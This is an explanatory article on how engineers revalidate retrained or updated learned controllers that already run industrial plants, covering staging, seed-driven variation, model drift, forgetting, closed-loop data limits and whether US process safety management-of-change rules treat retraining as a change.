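# Revalidating retrained or updated learned controllers that already run a plant in closed loop

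## What is being updated when a controller already runs the plant?

In an automatically controlled industrial plant, instruments measure temperatures, levels, flows and concentrations, and a computer compares the readings with targets and adjusts valves, pumps and fans to reduce the difference. Engineers have mostly written the rules for these adjustments by hand or derived them from physics. A learned controller is one whose behaviour comes wholly or partly from a model fitted to data. It may be a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward) or an optimiser that relies on a neural network's predictions. A few learned controllers now run distillation columns and cooling plants without an operator approving each move, but only after they were tested. Retraining the model changes the controller, so the test records no longer describe it exactly, and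 engineers have to decide how much of that testing still counts.

### An aeration basin

An invented but ordinary wastewater plant serves as the example here. In its aeration basin, bacteria use dissolved oxygen to break down organic matter and convert ammonia to nitrate. Blowers supply the air. *Incremental machine learning and genetic algorithm*, a study of a full-scale plant, reports that aeration accounts for more than half of the plant's power consumption, and that many plants still over-aerate and under-aerate as the load varies through the day. If there is too little oxygen, ammonia passes through to the river. Too much wastes electricity, and the internal recycle carries oxygen back into the unaerated zone, where it hinders the bacteria that turn nitrate into nitrogen gas.

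A learned controller at this plant reads the incoming flow, the ammonia concentration, the water temperature and the airflow. Every fifteen minutes it sets a new dissolved-oxygen target between 0.8 and 2.5 milligrams per litre. It has run for a year, during which the plant replaced the diffusers that release the air, a technician recalibrated an ammonia probe, and a food factory connected to the sewer. The engineers now want to retrain the controller on that year's data.

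Real projects come close to this situation. *Development and deployment of data driven optimization models in full scale wastewater*, a conference paper on software from the engineering firm Jacobs, describes learned models at eight full-scale plants. The model at the first plant, in Tucson, was meant to reduce the power used for aeration and stayed online from April 2022 until July 2024.

### Where the controller sits

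The basin's learned controller works in the supervisory layer, where it chooses the setpoints, or target values, that base-layer loops follow. It does not control the blowers directly. A base-layer loop does that by adjusting air valves to keep the measured oxygen close to its setpoint, as *Dynamic Modelling, Process Control, and Monitoring of Selected Biological and Advanced Oxidation*, a review of wastewater control, describes. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) describes the same hierarchy in chemical plants, with each layer acting on its own timescale.

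A safety shutdown system is separate from both. It trips equipment when a measurement crosses a hard limit. Engineers keep it independent of ordinary control because, as E2G's *Engineering 101* explains, shared sensors or logic would let a single fault disable both control and shutdown. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017) reproduces the diagram of protection layers from IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems. The diagram also includes alarms, operator supervision, mechanical protection and emergency response. In *OperAItor* (2026), a proposed framework for running chemical processes with software agents, a supervisory request changes a setpoint, the base layer computes a command from it, and the interlocks (automatic protective overrides) have final authority over what reaches the plant.

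This layering limits what a bad update can do, but the update can still do plenty of harm within the permitted range, because the base-layer loop will hold a poor setpoint as accurately as a good one. If the retrained controller kept the basin at 0.8 milligrams per litre through a cold weekend of heavy load, the plant would breach its discharge permit, probably without tripping any interlock.

Some learned controllers work at a lower level and set valves directly. One at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, sets two valves on a butadiene distillation column. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, sponsored coverage of a 2026 conference talk, operators used to adjust those valves about every fifteen minutes. Rule-based limits constrain the controller, and the plant kept its existing alarms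 and interlocks active.

### Three operating stages

A controller usually gains control of a plant in stages. In shadow mode, it computes actions from live data, but none are applied. In advisory mode, it proposes actions and operators decide whether to apply them. With closed-loop authority, it writes setpoints or actuator commands to the plant without an operator approving each one. Shadow mode shows what the controller would have done but not how the plant would have responded. Advisory mode also shows how the plant responds, but only to the actions operators choose to apply.

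Control Global reports that ENEOS trained its controller on a simulator, and that operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and entering the ones they accepted before it moved to closed-loop control. Google took a similar route with data-centre cooling. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) report that Google replaced a 2016 recommendation system with direct control because operators found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) put the advisory system's savings at around 40 percent of cooling energy. Gamble and Gao gave about 30 percent for the direct controller, which they had deliberately confined to a narrower operating range. The two figures are only loosely comparable because their baselines may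 differ.

The incumbent is the version now in control, and the candidate is the updated version proposed to replace it. Restaging means sending an updated controller back through shadow or advisory mode before it regains closed-loop authority.

### What retraining alters

Himmel and colleagues divide the field into machine learning that supplies a model of the plant for a controller to use and machine learning that supplies the controller itself. Separating three designs helps when judging an update, because the retrained part does a different job in each.

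**A policy** maps measurements straight to actions. Yokogawa (2022), which developed the ENEOS controller's algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, describes it as generating a control policy. In most recent research the policy is a neural network, called a "policy network". Retraining changes the map, so any combination of measurements may lead to a different valve position. The policy has no separate parts for predicting the plant's behaviour and for specifying which behaviour is preferred. An engineer who wants to know what changed has to feed both versions the same inputs and compare the outputs.

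**A learned value or prediction model searched by an optimiser** has no such map. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, built one for the chiller plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building, where it cut energy use by about 9 and 13 percent against rule-based control. Ten neural networks take the current measurements and a candidate set of setpoints, and predict energy use plus 24 quantities that must stay within limits. Every five minutes the software generates up to 100,000 candidates that respect fixed limits on the actions. It discards those likely to break a limit on the plant's condition, and usually picks the survivor with the lowest predicted energy, after a penalty for disagreement among the networks. For an upper limit *u*, a candidate survives if

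μ + ασ ≤ *u*

where μ is the networks' average prediction, σ is the spread between them and α is a chosen degree of caution, here 1.

Retraining changes everything except the fixed action limits. Suppose the limit on water temperature is 45°F and the incumbent's networks predict 44.6°F for some action, with a spread of 0.3°F. The sum is 44.9°F, so the action stays available. If the retrained networks predict the same average with a spread of 0.5°F, the sum is 45.1°F and the controller rules the action out. Luo and colleagues say that they could guarantee the action limits, but that the limits on the plant's condition held only if the predictions were right.

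Google's data-centre controller, as Gamble and Gao describe it, has the same structure, with networks that predict and an optimiser that selects. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning because it may be predictive control, but the label makes little difference to someone checking an update.

**Model predictive control (MPC)** uses a process model to predict the plant's future response, chooses the control moves that minimise an objective function within set constraints, and repeats the calculation at the next step. Engineers may fit the model, often a linear one, to plant test data, or train a neural network instead. *Machine learning-based input-augmented Koopman modeling and predictive control of nonlinear processes* (2024) applies MPC with a learned model to a simulated wastewater plant, where the controller adjusts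 the internal recycle flow and the oxygen transfer in one chamber. *Evaluating Model Predictive Control for Aeration System Efficiency and Reliability* (2024) describes a pilot of MPC for aeration at a working plant run by the utility Metro Water Recovery.

Retraining an MPC changes its model of how the plant responds but leaves the cost function, constraints and horizon as the engineers wrote them. That probably makes it the easiest of the three to inspect, since an engineer can plot the old and new predictions for the same increase in air. However, the controller applies its ammonia limit to the model's forecast, so ammonia in the plant can exceed the limit if the forecast is wrong. Kunze, Scheurenberg and colleagues (2024) note in *In-Situ Model Validation for Continuous Processes Using In-Network Computing* that small model errors usually reduce performance slightly, whereas large ones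 can cause considerable damage to the plant.

### What makes up a controller version

The model's weights are the obvious thing to put a version number on, and they are only part of what fixes behaviour. The cooling trials of Luo and colleagues show how much else there is:

- **Weights.** Ten sets of them in this case, one per network.
- **Training data and settings.** The choice of records, the random seed, the learning rate. To get the model to learn what the condenser pumps did to energy use, the team discarded all the records made under rule-based control, although these outnumbered the learned controller's own by about ten to one.
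- **Code around the model.** A hand-written rule chose how many chillers to run. Other settings fixed the caution factor α and had the controller try an exploratory action 5 percent of the time.
- **Constraints.** There were 59 on the actions and 24 on the plant's condition, and the team relaxed some of them when they turned out too tight.
- **Input mapping.** Which instrument feeds which input, in what units, and how the software fills gaps. The team found sensors whose units did not match the constants in the constraints.
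- **Runtime software.** This includes the code that turns a chosen setpoint into raw equipment commands, which engineers changed several times during the live experiments.

An edit to any of these makes a new controller version, even without retraining (safety law has its own test for what counts as a change). In 2018 Gamble and Gao expected to widen their controller's operating range as the technology matured, which would let the same weights produce actions that the old limits had blocked. In the aeration basin, a technician might set a new probe to report ammonium as nitrogen where the old one reported the whole ion. The readings would fall by about a fifth, and the same weights would give different oxygen targets.

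### Why plants retrain, and what happens if they don't

Plants change while their controllers run them. Luo and colleagues explain that chillers lose capacity over months to years as scale, biofilm and dirt coat their heat exchangers, then regain efficiency at once when cleaned. Sensors drift until recalibration abruptly corrects them. Seasons and feedstock vary too. Himmel and colleagues list design modifications, ageing equipment and new operating regimes as further reasons why historical data stop representing the plant. Staff sometimes retrain a controller that still works well. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, staff at Yokkaichi call their current model fully reliable but are building another to hold the column level within about 2 percent of target instead of 5.

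Leaving a controller alone therefore also carries a risk. *From Drift to Adaptation to the failed ML model* (Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a fitted model becomes outdated. In data drift, the distribution of inputs changes, as when the food factory sends stronger sewage to the basin. In concept drift, the relation between inputs and outputs changes, as when new diffusers dissolve more oxygen from the same airflow. The paper studies a neural network that predicted a pressure drop across an air preheater at a 660-megawatt power station. Trained on January data, the network explained about 98 percent of the variance in its test set. It failed between 7 and 10 April under the paper's criterion, which is a daily error more than twice the test error three times in a row.

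That network only monitored the plant, and its April readings were averaged over eight minutes, while the January readings were averaged over ten. The researchers name the new sampling interval as a possible cause alongside drift, so part of the failure may be an input-mapping problem. Still, a controller using a stale model would act on errors of that size. *Earning The Right To Close The Loop in Industrial AI*, a vendor-sponsored post by itotinsider, says industry learned in the 1990s that advanced process control, the family of methods that includes MPC, needed continuous upkeep in closed loop because its models drifted.

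Controllers go stale at different rates. The manager of the ENEOS controller told Control Global that it coped with seasonal swings of about 40°C and daily changes in feed over the following year, and that it has now run for more than four years without model-related problems. The plant installed a revised model in April 2022, however, so the controller has not gone unchanged.

Retraining can also cause regressions, which are situations that the incumbent handled acceptably but the candidate does not. Ashraf and colleagues describe catastrophic forgetting, in which a model tuned to new data predicts poorly on the older data it once fitted. If the basin's engineers favour data from recent dry months, the candidate may handle the food factory well but a winter storm badly.

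### The possible answers

The basin's engineers have four broad options once the candidate is ready. Full restaging treats the candidate as a new controller, so it goes back to shadow mode, then to advisory mode, and only then returns to closed-loop control. Partial restaging shortens or skips a stage. For example, the candidate might spend two weeks in shadow mode and then run in closed loop within a narrower band of oxygen targets.

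With a regression-test gate, engineers run the candidate through a fixed set of recorded and simulated situations, such as a storm, a quiet night or a failed ammonia probe, before it controls the plant. If it performs acceptably wherever the incumbent did, it takes over directly. With a routine update, engineers install the candidate like any other software release, monitor it afterwards, and keep the incumbent ready to put back in control (rollback).

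Each option has a drawback. If a plant retrains its controller every quarter but needs six months to restage it, a newer candidate will always be waiting before the last one has finished, and the running controller becomes more out of date in the meantime. A routine update avoids the wait, but the candidate's first run in the basin is then on real sewage under a real discharge permit.

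## How much can behaviour change when only the data, the random seed or a setting changes?

The risk of that first run depends on how differently a retrained controller can behave from the one it replaces. Researchers at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich tested this with the algorithm, network and plant unchanged. They used the Industrial Benchmark, a simulated plant designed to be about as hard to control as real industrial systems.

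### Ten training runs on the same data

The Industrial Benchmark has three adjustable variables (velocity, gain and shift) and a load that the controller cannot influence. Each step carries a penalty equal to the resources consumed plus three times a fatigue term. Hein, Udluft and colleagues (2017), in *Batch Reinforcement Learning on the Industrial Benchmark*, recorded 100,000 steps of random actions and fitted recurrent neural networks to predict consumption and fatigue. They then trained a policy network against those predictions in ten independent runs. The records and predictive networks stayed the same across runs, but each run used a new, randomly drawn learning rate, so the seed was not the only thing that varied.

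All ten policies finished with similar training errors, but their average cost on the benchmark ranged from 162.9 to 172.6, a spread of about 6 percent. At the lightest load, it ranged from 95.8 to 122.3.

| Load | Cost per step, run 1 | Cost per step, run 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 111.1 | 95.9 |
| 50 | 160.6 | 161.0 |
| 80 | 193.1 | 204.7 |
| Mean of ten loads | 165.1 | 166.4 |

Suppose run 1 is the incumbent and run 4 the candidate. Their average costs are within 1 percent of each other, but the candidate's cost is 14 percent lower at the lightest load and 6 percent higher at a load of 80. If a cost of 193 was acceptable at a load of 80 and 205 is not, the candidate has a regression that the average doesn't show. The benchmark is random, so chance explains some of the gap, though probably not most of the spread at light load.

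Hein and colleagues also asked whether they could use the predictive networks to identify good policies without running them. They compared the networks' estimates of reward over the next 50 steps with the true reward. Better policies usually had higher estimates, so the estimates helped to reject poor ones. They helped less in choosing among ten finished policies with similar training errors. The researchers attribute the spread in those policies' real performance to their sensitivity to prediction errors. A policy trained against a model can settle on actions that look good only because the model is wrong about them.

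Another method in the study had no policy network. Instead, an optimiser ran a new search on the predictive networks at every step, and its average cost over ten runs stayed between 159.6 and 160.2. All ten runs used the same predictive networks and differed only in the search's starting points, so the result doesn't show what happens when the networks are retrained, which is the case that matters for an update.

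### Why the same recipe gives a different controller

Training starts from random weights. The software then processes the records in small batches, in random order, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the error. A different start or order therefore leads to different final weights. Reinforcement learning adds random exploratory actions and any randomness in the simulator. Researchers now usually report results over 5 to 20 seeds because of this randomness, according to the review *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026).

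Fixing the seed makes a training run repeatable. In *GzDRL* (2026), a paper on training software for simulated robots, five runs of a hovering task with the same seed produced identical weights at every checkpoint. Five runs with different seeds had no checkpoint in common, and their final scores had a standard deviation of about 7 percent of the mean. A fixed seed is useful for record-keeping, but it will not keep a retrained controller close to the one already running, because adding a year of new data changes the batches and therefore every weight update.

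Many different sets of weights can fit the same records. The records constrain a network's output in conditions the plant has already operated in, but elsewhere the output depends largely on chance details of training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documented this in image classifiers. Models that differed only in their random seed performed almost the same on the ordinary test set, but their performance on deliberately corrupted images differed substantially.

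Control makes the problem worse, because a controller's actions determine which conditions it meets next. A small early difference between two versions puts the plant in a slightly different state, where their actions may differ more. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, measured the effect on a cheap robot arm that had to pick up a ball. Four versions of one policy, trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different seeds, differed by about 1 percent in their error on demonstrations kept out of training. On the real arm, they started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten attempts. The most common failure was that the arm never left its rest position. No set of demonstrations can contain that situation, because the human demonstrator always moves.

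Ten attempts per version is a small sample, and a different type of policy in the same study varied no more between seeds than chance would produce. An earlier report on the same experiments, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), found no clear sign that any one seed stayed better as the amount of data changed, so reusing a lucky seed for every update would probably not have worked.

A controller that searches a learned model has a related problem, because the model can predict well and still be wrong about what an action does. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks trained to predict operating cost from the same records of a simulated polymerisation reactor. The settings were identical, except that one network had to be convex in the actions, so that its predicted cost had only one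 minimum. The unconstrained network explained 99 percent of the variance in cost and the convex one 73 percent. When each network was used to adjust a controller's actions over 100 simulated runs, the convex network reduced cost more steadily. The two often disagreed about whether to raise or lower the coolant temperature. A difference in structure is a larger change than a new seed, but in this comparison accuracy on recorded data did not determine how the networks would respond to an action.

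### How large the variation is

In some experiments, results vary little between seeds. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026), which trained policies for simulated navigation and manipulation on fixed data sets, reports variances between 0.001 and 0.006 in the success rate. If success is measured from 0 to 1, the standard deviation is roughly 3 to 8 percentage points. In *CODS* (2026), a study of how to select training data, the random seeds together accounted for 29 percent of the variance in performance, and the data set and configuration accounted for the other 71 percent. The 71 percent includes differences between tasks, so it probably overstates the effect of new data at a single plant.

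The experiments disagree partly because they average over different things. *Learned Bow Control on a Measured Bowed-String Model* (2026) describes a policy that moves a simulated violin bow. Across five training seeds and ten starting conditions, the policy kept the string vibrating properly for an average of 77.5 percent of the time, and the averages for the five seeds differed by only 1.3 points. Within a single playing condition, the standard deviation across twenty seeds was typically about 10 points. The Industrial Benchmark runs also had similar averages but large differences at particular loads.

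Changing only the random seed can change the strategy a controller learns. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot trained with some seeds learned to turn a peg by dropping it over the hole and catching it again. This worked in simulation but tended to fail on hardware. The researchers trained several policies and kept the one that performed best with random errors added to its actions.

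These results all come from simulators and laboratory robots, so their percentages do not carry over to an aeration basin. But the same pattern may well hold there, with a retrained controller's average performance barely changing while its behaviour in a particular situation changes a good deal.

### When a small difference in action matters

Even a version that stays close to the incumbent on every recorded situation can behave very differently in closed loop. Consider a plant with one measurement x, its deviation from target, and one action u that takes effect a step late:

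x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.5u(t−1)

The controller reacts in proportion to the deviation, u(t) = −kx(t), where k is its gain. Substituting this into the plant equation gives

x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.5k·x(t−1)

To see whether deviations grow or shrink, try a solution of the form x(t) = zᵗ. Dividing through by zᵗ⁻¹ leaves the characteristic equation

z² − z + 0.5k = 0

The loop is stable if both roots have a magnitude below 1. When k exceeds 0.5, the roots are a complex pair, so x oscillates. Each root then has a magnitude of √(0.5k), because their product is 0.5k. The magnitude reaches 1 at k = 2, and the loop is stable for 0 < k < 2.

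If the incumbent controller has k = 1.5, the magnitude is √0.75, or about 0.866, so a disturbance shrinks by about 13 percent a step. If retraining raises k to 2.1, the magnitude becomes √1.05, or about 1.025, and the oscillation grows by about 2.5 percent a step.

Someone comparing the two versions on the incumbent's logs could easily miss this. If the incumbent has kept |x| below 0.1, the two versions' actions differ by at most 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, which is 3 percent of the range of an actuator that runs from −1 to 1. Yet the new oscillation doubles in amplitude in about 28 steps, or seven hours if the controller acts every fifteen minutes like the one in the aeration basin. A limit on u would eventually stop the growth, but the plant would keep cycling.

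The example depends on the incumbent being near its stability limit, where a one-third increase in gain was enough to destabilise the loop. It does not show that well-damped loops are fragile. If k had started at 0.5 and risen by the same 0.6, to 1.1, the magnitude would be 0.74 and disturbances would still shrink by about a quarter each step. An engineer therefore needs to know the loop's stability margin before deciding whether a difference of 0.06 is small. Dividing the difference by the deviation instead of the actuator range would also have exposed the problem, by showing that the retrained controller reacts 40 percent more strongly.

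### Losing what the incumbent had learned

Training on new data can also make a controller worse in conditions it used to handle well. When engineers continue training an existing network on recent records, the weights change to fit those records, and the training does nothing to preserve the fit to older ones. Refitting from scratch on old and new records together avoids this overwriting. A refitted controller can still perform poorly in older conditions if engineers leave out the older records or if recent ones greatly outnumber them.

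Two recent papers on reinforcement learning for cyber-physical systems (machinery under software control) found forgetting hard to prevent. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a controller trained on a series of tasks got worse at the earlier ones. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights most important for previous tasks, reduced the forgetting but did not stop it, and adjusting its settings made little difference. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared three algorithms, and all of them forgot. Those that replay stored experience while learning resisted forgetting better, but for one of them, SAC, replay only delayed and slowed the loss.

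The amount of experience to store is also a setting. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) reports that small stores cause heavy and unstable forgetting, while very large ones bring back outdated records that conflict with new ones. The basin's engineers face the same trade-off because their only storm data comes from last winter, when the basin still had the old diffusers.

In the power-station study by Ashraf and colleagues, the error after an update depended on both the update method and the size of the data batches. After their pressure-drop model failed in April, they updated it in three ways: by retraining every layer, by retraining only the last layer, and by combining several networks. With five-day batches, retraining every layer gave the largest error on the rest of April, 0.067 against 0.040 for retraining only the last layer. With eight-day batches, it gave the smallest error, 0.038.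 The researchers name forgetting as a risk of retraining every layer, but they scored the updated models only on the remaining April data, so the figures don't measure how well any of them would still have predicted January.

### Settings that change what the controller is trying to do

Settings that affect only how training proceeds can still change a controller's behaviour a great deal. Hein and colleagues trained policies with neural fitted Q-iteration for 200 rounds. The policies improved for 30 to 40 rounds and then deteriorated, and by the last round the example policy they show could no longer control the plant. Data preparation can also have large effects. When Cowling removed the idle seconds before the first movement in each demonstration, one policy went from 2 successes in 40 attempts to 34 in 70.

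Other settings, such as the horizon (how far ahead the controller counts rewards), change the objective, so even a perfectly trained controller would act differently. The optimiser in the Industrial Benchmark study counted rewards over 50 steps and weighted each one 0.972 times as much as the one before, so the last counted a quarter as much as the first. With a multiplier of 0.9, the last would count only about half a percent as much, and damage that shows up late would have almost no effect on the controller's actions.

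A constraint margin determines which actions are available. In the earlier example of a 45°F limit on water temperature, raising the caution factor from 1 to 2 increases the incumbent's sum from 44.9°F to 45.2°F, which rules the action out even though the networks are unchanged.

A move penalty charges the controller for each adjustment. Suppose an adjustment u changes the deviation from x to x + 0.5u, and the controller minimises

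(x + 0.5u)² + ru²

where r is the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives u = −0.5x/(0.25 + r). Cutting r from 0.25 to 0.05 raises the gain from 1.0 to 1.67, which could use up much of a loop's stability margin if the response has a delay that this simple model leaves out.

Changing the weight between competing aims has a similar effect. *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search* (Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna, 2024) varied a weight between earning reward and imitating the behaviour in the data. In a simple grid world, the policy copied the old behaviour at a weight of 0, still mostly followed it at 0.4, and headed for the reward at higher values. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of building control, twelve weights on comfort produced a curve of compromises between energy use and discomfort.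 The study used a separate search of 128 trials to find suitable training settings for each weight. Changing such a weight while keeping the old training settings may therefore produce a poorly trained controller as well as a different compromise.

### Why a well-run plant produces poor training data

A good incumbent controller keeps the plant steady and reacts to the same conditions in the same way. Its logs therefore contain few examples of different actions in similar conditions, and a model needs such examples to learn what the actions do. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), on data-centre cooling, describes the same weakness in logs from routine rule-based control.

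The one-measurement plant shows how bad this can get. Suppose the next model may also use the previous deviation:

x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t−1) + c·x(t−1)

The true values are b = 0.5 and c = 0. But in the incumbent's logs, u(t−1) always equals −1.5x(t−1), so the last two terms combine into (c − 1.5b)·x(t−1), and any pair with c − 1.5b = −0.75 fits the logs perfectly. One such pair is b = 0 and c = −0.75, which means the action has no effect. Another is b = −0.5 and c = −1.5, which gets the direction of the effect wrong. More logs of the same kind would not help. Luo and colleagues discarded their rule-based records because they met a practical version of this problem.

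Control engineers have studied for decades whether closed-loop logs can determine a plant model. *An Algorithm for Finding Process Identification Intervals from Normal Operating Data* (Bittencourt, Isaksson and colleagues, 2015) reviews the theory for linear plants. If the setpoint never moves, the logs can determine the model only when the controller is complex enough relative to the model. Ordinary industrial controllers are rarely complex enough for a detailed model. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives a small example in which two plant parameters are identifiable without feedback but not once a controller closes the loop.

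Three years of logs can contain far less information about the effects of actions than their size suggests. Bittencourt and colleagues searched 37 months of records from 195 control loops at a chemical plant, about 1.15 billion samples. Their algorithm looked for a clear change in the setpoint or the input, then tested whether the input had influenced the output. It marked about 1.45 percent of the samples as potentially useful. They designed it to find data for simple models of single loops, so a larger model might extract something from the rest.

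*Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider, 2026) proves that even when the data cannot determine a whole linear system, they still determine its behaviour within the region that the experiment could reach. A retrained model may therefore be sound for the conditions and actions the incumbent controller used. Problems arise when the new controller acts differently, which is usually the reason for retraining.

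Deliberate setpoint changes or occasional exploratory actions keep the data from always pairing the same plant condition with the same control action. At the 5 percent exploration rate that Luo and colleagues used, their cooling controller would take about 14 exploratory actions a day. Reducing the rate to 1 percent would disturb the plant less but leave about three a day for training the next model.

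Najib and colleagues tested repeated retraining on the Industrial Benchmark. In each round they trained ten policies, ran each for 200 steps, added the new records to the old and trained again. In one version they also rewarded the policies for behaving differently from one another. After four rounds the average cost had fallen from 216.5 in the initial data to 182.7 with this reward and 188.9 without it. The standard errors were 1.2 and 4.8, so repeated experiments agreed more closely with the reward. The predicted costs were also closer to the true ones. A second experiment, with a different safety mechanism and different starting data, found a smaller gain in cost and no clear difference in prediction accuracy. In both experiments the average cost fell even without the reward, so retraining on a controller's own logs can still help, but the results varied more. By the third round of the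 second experiment, the standard error was 15.2 without the reward and 1.4 with it.

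## Do plant safety rules treat a retrained model as a change?

Before engineers at a hazardous plant rewrite an interlock or install a different type of pump, they normally have to put the work through management of change, a formal review of alterations to equipment, technology or procedures. Regulators wrote most of the rules for this review before any plant ran a learned controller, and the rules do not mention retraining. They may still cover it, depending largely on how the plant's own documents describe the controller.

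### The US process safety rule

The main US rule is 29 CFR 1910.119, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR), which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces. With some exceptions, it applies to processes that involve a listed chemical above a threshold quantity, or at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or low-flashpoint liquid in one place. A US column like the butadiene column at Yokkaichi would be covered if it held that much. The aeration basin and most office cooling plants would not be covered.

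Paragraph (l) of the rule requires employers to follow a written procedure whenever they change the chemicals, equipment, technology or working procedures of a covered process, or change a facility in a way that affects one. Before any change, they must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, the time it needs and who must authorise it. They must also train the affected operators and maintenance workers before the changed part of the process starts up.

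The paragraph exempts only a "replacement in kind", which the rule defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". The legal question for a retrained controller is therefore whether new weights in the same network satisfy the old controller's design specification.

### The case for calling new weights a replacement in kind

Suppose engineers at a US butadiene column retrain a policy that sets two valves. The new network has the same number of layers, reads the same instruments, and moves the same valves within the same limits. The engineers could compare the new weights to a new valve that replaces a worn one. SAFTENG's *Replacement in Kind*, a practitioner's commentary, challenges industry's years-old habit of treating a valve as a replacement in kind if its materials and its pressure and temperature specifications match the old one's.

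OSHA's non-mandatory guidance, printed as an appendix to the rule, offers some support for the view that retraining is not a change. Under the guidance, operators need flexibility to keep a process safe within its established limits on pressure, temperature and flow, and only operation outside those limits requires review. A controller confined to the same limits arguably does only what an operator could do on an ordinary shift.

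If every refit needs a formal review, plants will probably retrain less often and run longer on models that no longer match the equipment.

### The case against

The same appendix lists "computer program revisions" among the equipment changes that employers should manage, next to changes in alarms and interlocks. Retraining a learned controller resembles such a revision, because the weights determine its actions as hand-written rules do in a conventional controller, and rewriting those rules would plainly revise the program. The exemption is therefore hard to defend on the grounds that only the numbers the program reads are different.

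The purpose of retraining matters too. The appendix in the eCFR text lists changes in operating conditions to improve yield or quality as a source of changes in process technology. The Yokkaichi staff building a model to hold the column level more tightly are seeking a similar improvement, although US law does not bind them.

Retraining a policy also differs from replacing a valve. Two valves built to the same ratings pass roughly the same flow at the same opening, but Hein and colleagues showed in ten training runs that policies with the same architecture can act very differently.

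Calling the update minor does not exempt it either. In a letter to Chevron, OSHA (1996) said that management of change applies even to an insignificant modification unless it is a replacement in kind. *Management of Organizational Change* (Fairfax, 2009), a memorandum from OSHA's director of enforcement, discusses how the management-of-change paragraph applies when a reorganisation or staffing change may affect a covered process. If a staffing change can need review, a new rule for moving two valves is probably not too intangible to count as a change.

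### What the design specification fixes

Both sides are arguing about the controller's specification, which the plant writes itself. So the same retraining can be a replacement in kind at one plant and a change at another, as three possible specifications for the column's controller show.

| What the specification fixes | Would random, untrained weights satisfy it? | Would a retrained policy satisfy it? |
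|---|---|---|
| Network size, inputs, outputs, file format and valve limits | Yes | Yes, whatever it has learned |
| Behaviour, such as holding the level within 5 percent of target through 40 test disturbances with a stated stability margin | Almost certainly not | Only if it passes the tests |
| One exact file, identified by a checksum | No | No |

If a specification covers only the file's form, an untrained network would also count as a replacement in kind, even though nobody would let one control a butadiene column. A plant that relies on the exemption therefore needs a specification that defines how the controller must behave, and test results showing that the candidate meets it.

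Even then, the exemption is safe only if the tests can detect an unsafe controller. In the earlier one-measurement example, the retrained controller made the loop unstable, yet its actions on the incumbent's logs looked almost the same as the incumbent's. The retrained controller would have passed a behavioural specification that limited only the difference in recorded actions, but failed one that required a stability margin.

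The stronger reading is that retraining counts as a change unless the plant has written and tested a behavioural specification. OSHA might read the rules differently. The letters and memorandum cited here date from 1992 to 2009, and none concerns a learned model.

The choice also affects which records are kept. OSHA (2006) confirmed that paragraph (l) does not require an employer to keep a file proving that a change was a replacement in kind. If the column's engineers classify every retraining that way, they may leave little for an inspector or their own successors to examine after an incident. OSHA noted that another paragraph still requires employers to compile information about the process equipment.

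### How much review a change requires

The rule requires a documented review before the change but lets the employer choose the tests, so the controller does not have to return to shadow mode just because the update counts as a change. Where the impact is "minor and well understood", the appendix suggests that a checklist may be enough, provided an authorised person reviews it and it is communicated to those affected. For a complex or significant design change, it suggests a hazard evaluation with approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments.

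A retrained policy does not clearly belong to either group. The engineers may have changed only the data, which makes the change look minor, but they will not understand its impact well until they have compared the two versions. So they probably have to do much of the testing before they can justify the short form of review.

Some changes also require a pre-startup safety review, in which the employer confirms, among other things, that procedures are adequate and employee training is complete. A modified facility needs this review only when the modification is significant enough to change the process safety information, the written record of the plant's chemicals, technology and equipment. That record includes the safe upper and lower limits for temperature, pressure, flow and composition, so widening one of those limits for a learned controller would change the record, but retraining the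 controller within the existing limits might not.

The wording of the controller's written description also affects what the employer must do after retraining. OSHA (1992) told a Texas engineering firm that it expected employers to include loop diagrams, flow charts and narrative descriptions of control and interlock systems in the process safety information. If the column's narrative reads "a learned controller adjusts two valves within fixed limits", it remains true after any retraining. If it also describes how the controller responds to a surge in feed, a new version may make it false, and the employer would then have to correct it and possibly carry out the pre-startup review.

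Management of change also covers temporary changes, such as a trial run. The appendix warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes. It recommends a time limit, because a temporary change without one tends to become permanent, and a check at the end that equipment and procedures have returned to their original condition. A candidate that runs the column for a four-week trial would therefore need an end date and a way to restore the incumbent.

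The rule is a poor fit for controllers that update themselves, because employers must address the five considerations "prior to any change", and a controller that adjusts its own weights overnight changes before anyone has looked at the result. An employer could try to authorise the updating procedure instead of each set of weights. Both the EU AI Act and drug-manufacturing rules have provisions for planning changes in advance, but paragraph (l) neither provides for this approach nor expressly prohibits it.

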